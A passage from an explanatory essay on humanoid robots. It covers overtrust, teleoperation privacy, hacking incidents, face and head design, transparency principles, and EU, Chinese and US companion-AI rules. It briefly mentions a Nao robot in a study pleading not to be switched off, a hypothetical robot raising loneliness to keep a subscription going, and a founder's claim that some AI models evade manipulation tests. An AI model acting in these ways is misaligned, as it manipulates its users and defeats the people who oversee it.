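An owner who watches NEO load a dishwasher under an employee's remote control may conclude that the robot can do it alone, and rely on it later when nobody is controlling it. An owner who thinks of NEO as a machine may also forget that somebody can be watching. A robot vacuum cleaner causes neither mistake because it does its one job without help.

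The controls 1X described are useful, but they depend on the company's software and staff. Blurring hides a face or body, but not necessarily a letter on the kitchen table. The robot also can't work in any area that owners close to it. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, told Stern that the company needs data from customers' homes to improve the product.

Single-purpose robots have had such failures too. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that test versions of iRobot's Roomba had photographed people at home in 2020, including a woman on the toilet. iRobot had sent the pictures to a contractor, Scale AI, whose workers labelled objects in them to train the software. Some of those workers then posted pictures in private online groups. iRobot said that these were development models and that the people in the homes had agreed to share data, but those people are very unlikely to have expected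 workers to post the pictures online.

Hackers can also take control of robots. In May 2024, they took over Ecovacs vacuums in several American cities, shouted racist abuse through the speakers and used one to chase a dog, according to Australia's ABC News. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that let an attacker within Bluetooth range take complete control of several Unitree models, including the G1 humanoid. An infected robot could then infect others nearby.

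A hijacked humanoid could do more harm than a hijacked robot vacuum. It could open the front door or knock somebody over, while an owner can pick up a vacuum and switch it off. People can also choose a vacuum without a camera, because many models navigate with lasers or bump sensors and clean well. A general-purpose humanoid needs to see for tasks such as putting away plates.

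## Whether design and law can reduce the social risks

Designers can keep a humanoid's reach and leave out most of the features that make a machine seem able to feel. To put away plates, a humanoid needs cameras, arms and hands, but not a mouth or eyebrows. Liu and colleagues, who want humanoids to fit closely into human surroundings, say a robot doesn't need a realistic face as long as people can read its posture, gaze and way of approaching.

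Leaving out the face does less to prevent overtrust. In the TU Berlin study, a robot's apparent ability to plan and act depended mostly on its body. A maker can't remove the arms and torso without losing the robot's reach. Narrow designs can also look alive by accident. *Elements of Robot Morphology* (Koike, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that a picking robot appeared to have no head or eyes in a side-view picture, but in motion its gripper looked like a face.

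### Heads, lights and soft covers

Makers have made very different choices about the head and surface:

| Robot | Head and surface | What the design does |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Round head with a ring of light | Gives people somewhere to look, without a face |
| Digit | Simple head with two lit eyes | Shows which way the robot is about to turn |
| NEO | Plain face, soft body in a knitted suit | Softens contact and suits a home |
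| Sprout | Lights, motorised eyebrows, soft panels | Invites social interaction and softens contact |
| Moxie | Animated face on a screen | Helps children practise social skills |
| UBTech U1 | Lifelike, full-size body | Offers emotional companionship |

Agility added eyes to Digit in 2023 and said they would signal information such as a change of direction to people nearby. Like a car's indicator, they are meant to show where the machine is going, and they don't suggest that it has feelings.

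Sprout is a 1.07-metre humanoid for developers, made by the American start-up Fauna Robotics. *Fauna Sprout* (2026) calls the robot's "character-like appearance" central to its purpose of enabling interaction based on social connection. The paper notes that most industrial humanoids have a featureless glossy surface instead of an expressive head. Sprout has eyebrows, which make a face noticeably more humanlike on the ABOT scale. Fauna chose moving parts and lights over a screen to emphasise that the robot is a physical object.

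Soft coverings are harder to judge because they make a robot both safer and nicer to touch. 1X and Fauna present them as safety features, but they can also add to a robot's appeal, as Paro's fur does. A company that softens a home robot for safety may therefore make it more lovable without intending to.

### How the job changes the best design

In *Why Context Matters*, Roesler, Naendrup-Poell and colleagues (2022) showed people online pictures of robots ranging from machine-like to humanlike and asked them to choose one for each of several jobs. People preferred less humanlike robots for industrial work and more humanlike ones for social work, and had no clear preference for service jobs. Choices from pictures show what people expect, not what works, but these results fit Roesler's earlier meta-analysis, in which humanlike features had consistent benefits only in social uses.

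An experiment with an industrial robot gives a stronger reason to leave out the face. Linda Onnasch and Clara Hildebrandt (2021) had people work with a robot with or without humanlike features. The features did not raise trust, and trust fell more steeply after the humanlike robot made a mistake. The features also drew people's eyes away from the parts of the task they needed to watch, which could cause accidents in a factory.

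Some humanlike cues are useful. In an online study, Onnasch and two colleagues (2022) showed people arrows, photographs of human eyes and drawings of abstract robot eyes, each pointing towards one side of a screen. The robot eyes shifted people's attention automatically, but the photographs did not. The researchers suspect that strong contrasts and clean lines made the drawn eyes easier to read. If the effect holds for real robots, designers can help people predict a robot's movements without making its face more human.

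The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, will push some makers towards such cues. Machines whose behaviour changes through learning must communicate their planned actions to operators in an understandable way. The regulation mentions words, gestures and facial expressions as ways of responding to people.

At home the trade-off is harder to avoid. A frail person may refuse help from a machine that seems cold, as machine-like designs often do, but the warmth that makes a robot acceptable may also make its owner attached to it. Makers can reduce the problem by keeping cues that show what the robot is about to do and leaving out those that suggest feelings it doesn't have. For example, a robot could turn its head towards a cup before lifting it, which helps the owner keep out of the way, without also raising its eyebrows sadly when the owner leaves.

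The same distinction applies to speech. A robot can say that it has never handled a glass this thin, and it need not claim to be nervous. The warning would also reduce overtrust. Pleasant small talk falls between giving useful information and claiming feelings, and some owners will want it.

### Transparency and its limits

In September 2010, two British research councils brought together experts in robotics, law and the arts, who wrote five principles for robots. The fourth says that designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". The group would allow robot pets and accepted that an illusion of feeling can give pleasure, but thought owners should always be able to see that it is an illusion.

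Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who helped write the principles, goes further in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). She argues that people should build robots as tools and never as companions or persons. Because people design and own robots and set their goals, she sees no need to create a machine that seems to deserve care. She argues that such machines waste affection that people could give one another and let makers shift blame onto the machine. The word "slaves" in the title drew criticism, but her aim was to stop people from treating machines as persons, not to defend cruelty.

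The Paro trial in New Zealand is evidence against her point about affection. Her point about blame is stronger and has support among lawyers. Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law in China, told Legal Daily in July 2026 that companies must not use a robot's "autonomous behaviour" to dilute their responsibility.

Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger's *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019) offers a less sweeping rule, that a humanlike feature should work the way people expect. The rule develops the idea of "honest anthropomorphism" from earlier work by Margot Kaminski and colleagues. People assume that someone who has closed their eyes or turned away can't see them. A robot that does the same while another camera keeps recording exploits that assumption. This is a practical concern for humanoids, since Figure 03 has cameras in its palms as well as its head.

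Honest anthropomorphism is a useful rule because it allows robots to have faces and shows designers what to fix. For example, if a robot closes its eyes, all its cameras should stop. Zhang similarly recommends a clear signal whenever a camera or microphone is on, and an easy way to switch it off. Applied strictly, the rule would also count against humanlike hands that can do much less than they appear to, which is close to Brooks's first law.

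The main objection to all these principles is that people bond with machines even when they know what the machines are. Weizenbaum's secretary, for example, had watched him write ELIZA. Caroline van Straten and colleagues (2020) tested the objection with 144 children aged eight and nine, who each met the robot Nao. They told some of the children that Nao lacked human abilities such as emotions and self-awareness. Those children saw the robot as less humanlike and trusted it less than the others did, but felt just as close to it.

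One short meeting can't show what happens over years, but the result suggests that honesty does more to prevent overtrust than to prevent attachment. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, however, write in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that people who know they are talking to a machine are much less likely to become emotionally dependent on it, though they offer no evidence for this.

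Technical standards don't yet fill the gap. Axelsson and colleagues note that ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, does not appear to address emotional safety. IEEE 7001 sets out levels of transparency that makers can measure a robot against, but it is voluntary.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to AI built into physical products, including robots, as well as to software sold separately. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

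The ban depends on behaviour and requires serious harm. A robot that has learned to mention loneliness on the evening a subscription is due may well be using a manipulative technique, but a regulator would still have to show that one more $499 payment to 1X, or its consequences, was a significant harm. The Act is more specific about workplaces, where it bans AI that infers people's emotions except for medical or safety reasons. A company in Europe therefore can't use a warehouse humanoid to monitor workers' moods in order to manage them.

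Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI that interacts directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems and for labelling AI-generated content, but it did not propose changing the date for this duty.

A robot's shape affects what its maker must disclose, because Article 50 of the EU AI Act doesn't require makers to tell people what is already obvious to a reasonably observant person. Digit is obviously a machine, but the maker of a convincing android might have to disclose that it is one. Even with an obvious robot like NEO, the owner may not know whether they are talking to software or to a 1X employee, and Article 50 doesn't require disclosure that a human has taken over. Privacy law may require it, and a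 light that comes on during remote sessions would be a simple way to tell people.

### China

China has the most detailed rules on humanlike AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, in force since 15 July 2026. The December 2025 draft covered "products or services" that interact emotionally with people. The final text covers only services, and only those that simulate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in a sustained emotional interaction. It excludes customer service, work assistants, education and research where they involve no such interaction, so it does not cover a Digit robot moving totes.

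The final text does not mention robots or bodies, but Zhang applies it to companion robots. 段 and colleagues treat children's companion toys as a typical case, but say the rules target manipulation by software that simulates feelings, not humanlike appearance. They suspect that people project more emotion onto a voice or text without a body, because it leaves more to the imagination. Zhang reads the limits on design more broadly, arguing that companies must not use humanlike features to blur the line between person and machine.

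Several articles address problems that researchers have found. Article 8 bans services from excessively flattering users to make them dependent at the expense of their real relationships, and from emotionally manipulating them into unreasonable decisions. Under Article 19, a service must stop promptly when the user asks and may not prolong the conversation to keep them. A companion robot that begged its owner not to switch it off, as Nao did in the experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, would probably break this rule.

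Article 14 bans virtual partners and relatives for minors, and requires a guardian's consent before children under 14 use other humanlike services. Article 20 requires companies to warn users before ending a service, if they can. A warning would help parents prepare a child, but it would not have kept Moxie running.

Some rules fit apps better than robots. Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. An owner who talks to a home robot for ten minutes, 20 times a day, would spend more than three hours with it without triggering the reminder.

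The fines are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives the maximum fine under the measures as 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), for cases that harm someone's life or health. That is half the price of Puzhi's cheapest wheeled humanoid. Regulators can also order a company to stop the service, which is a much greater threat, and other laws carry their own penalties.

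The threat seems to have worked on large platforms. The Doubao and Qwen apps closed their customisable AI agents on the day the rules took effect, according to *给AI玩具拟人化互动划红线 业内呼吁细化执行标准*, a report in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报. Physical products were slower to change. Most of the AI toys and companion robots for minors that the newspaper's reporter found in Shanghai shops that month had no effective limits on use and no way for parents to monitor it. All five companion robots that a shopping app recommended let parents see how their child used them, but only one had features such as a time limit.

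Companies also complain that terms such as "emotional manipulation" are too vague. Li Qingdu, the founder of Zhuoyide, which makes lifelike robots, told the newspaper that developers are exploring standard test conversations, scored for flattery and manipulation. Li added that some AI models can already evade such checks.

UBTech launched the U1 two weeks before the rules took effect. The company insists that the robot offers companionship and is not a boyfriend, girlfriend or partner. Legal Daily reports that an unnamed full-size lifelike robot, launched at about the same time, had more than 13,000 orders before its launch event ended. On 4 July two Chinese industry bodies called on makers to build ethics into the design and advertising of companion humanoids, according to Yicai. Zhang would bar advertisements that promise to replace a family's love or cure loneliness.

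### American states

The United States has no federal law on companion AI, but New York and California have state laws. New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025, covers AI that simulates a lasting relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and discussing personal matters. At the start of a conversation, providers must tell users that they are not talking to a human, though they need not give this opening notice more than once a day. If the conversation continues, they must repeat the notice at least every three hours. They must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

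California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers AI that gives humanlike replies and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Providers must give notice that the AI is not human if a reasonable person could mistake it for one. They must also give users they know to be minors a reminder at least every three hours. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

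Neither state's law has a general exception for robots. California's law excludes voice assistants in speakers only if they don't sustain a relationship with the user or say things likely to provoke an emotional response. A home humanoid that remembers its owner's troubles and asks about them would probably fall under both laws.

| Rule | Does it cover a physical robot? | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
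| EU ban on manipulation | Yes | Manipulative behaviour that causes or is likely to cause significant harm |
| EU disclosure duty | Yes | Direct interaction with people, unless the AI is obvious, which can depend on shape |
| China's Interim Measures | Probably, if it offers companionship | Sustained emotional interaction |
| New York's companion law | Probably, if it acts as a companion | Simulating a lasting relationship |
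| California's SB 243 | Probably, if it acts as a companion | Humanlike replies that can meet social needs |

These laws mainly regulate what a machine does, which fits the evidence that conversation affects attachment more than a torso and legs do. A company can't avoid them by putting the same companion software in a plain box, and a factory humanoid that doesn't talk isn't subject to rules meant for chatbots.

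The five rules do much less about overtrust. A home robot can say that it is an AI and avoid all emotional talk, yet still look able to carry hot soup safely past a toddler when it isn't. Laws on product safety and misleading advertising may apply after an accident or a false claim, but none of the five rules requires a maker to tell owners how often the robot fails at each chore.
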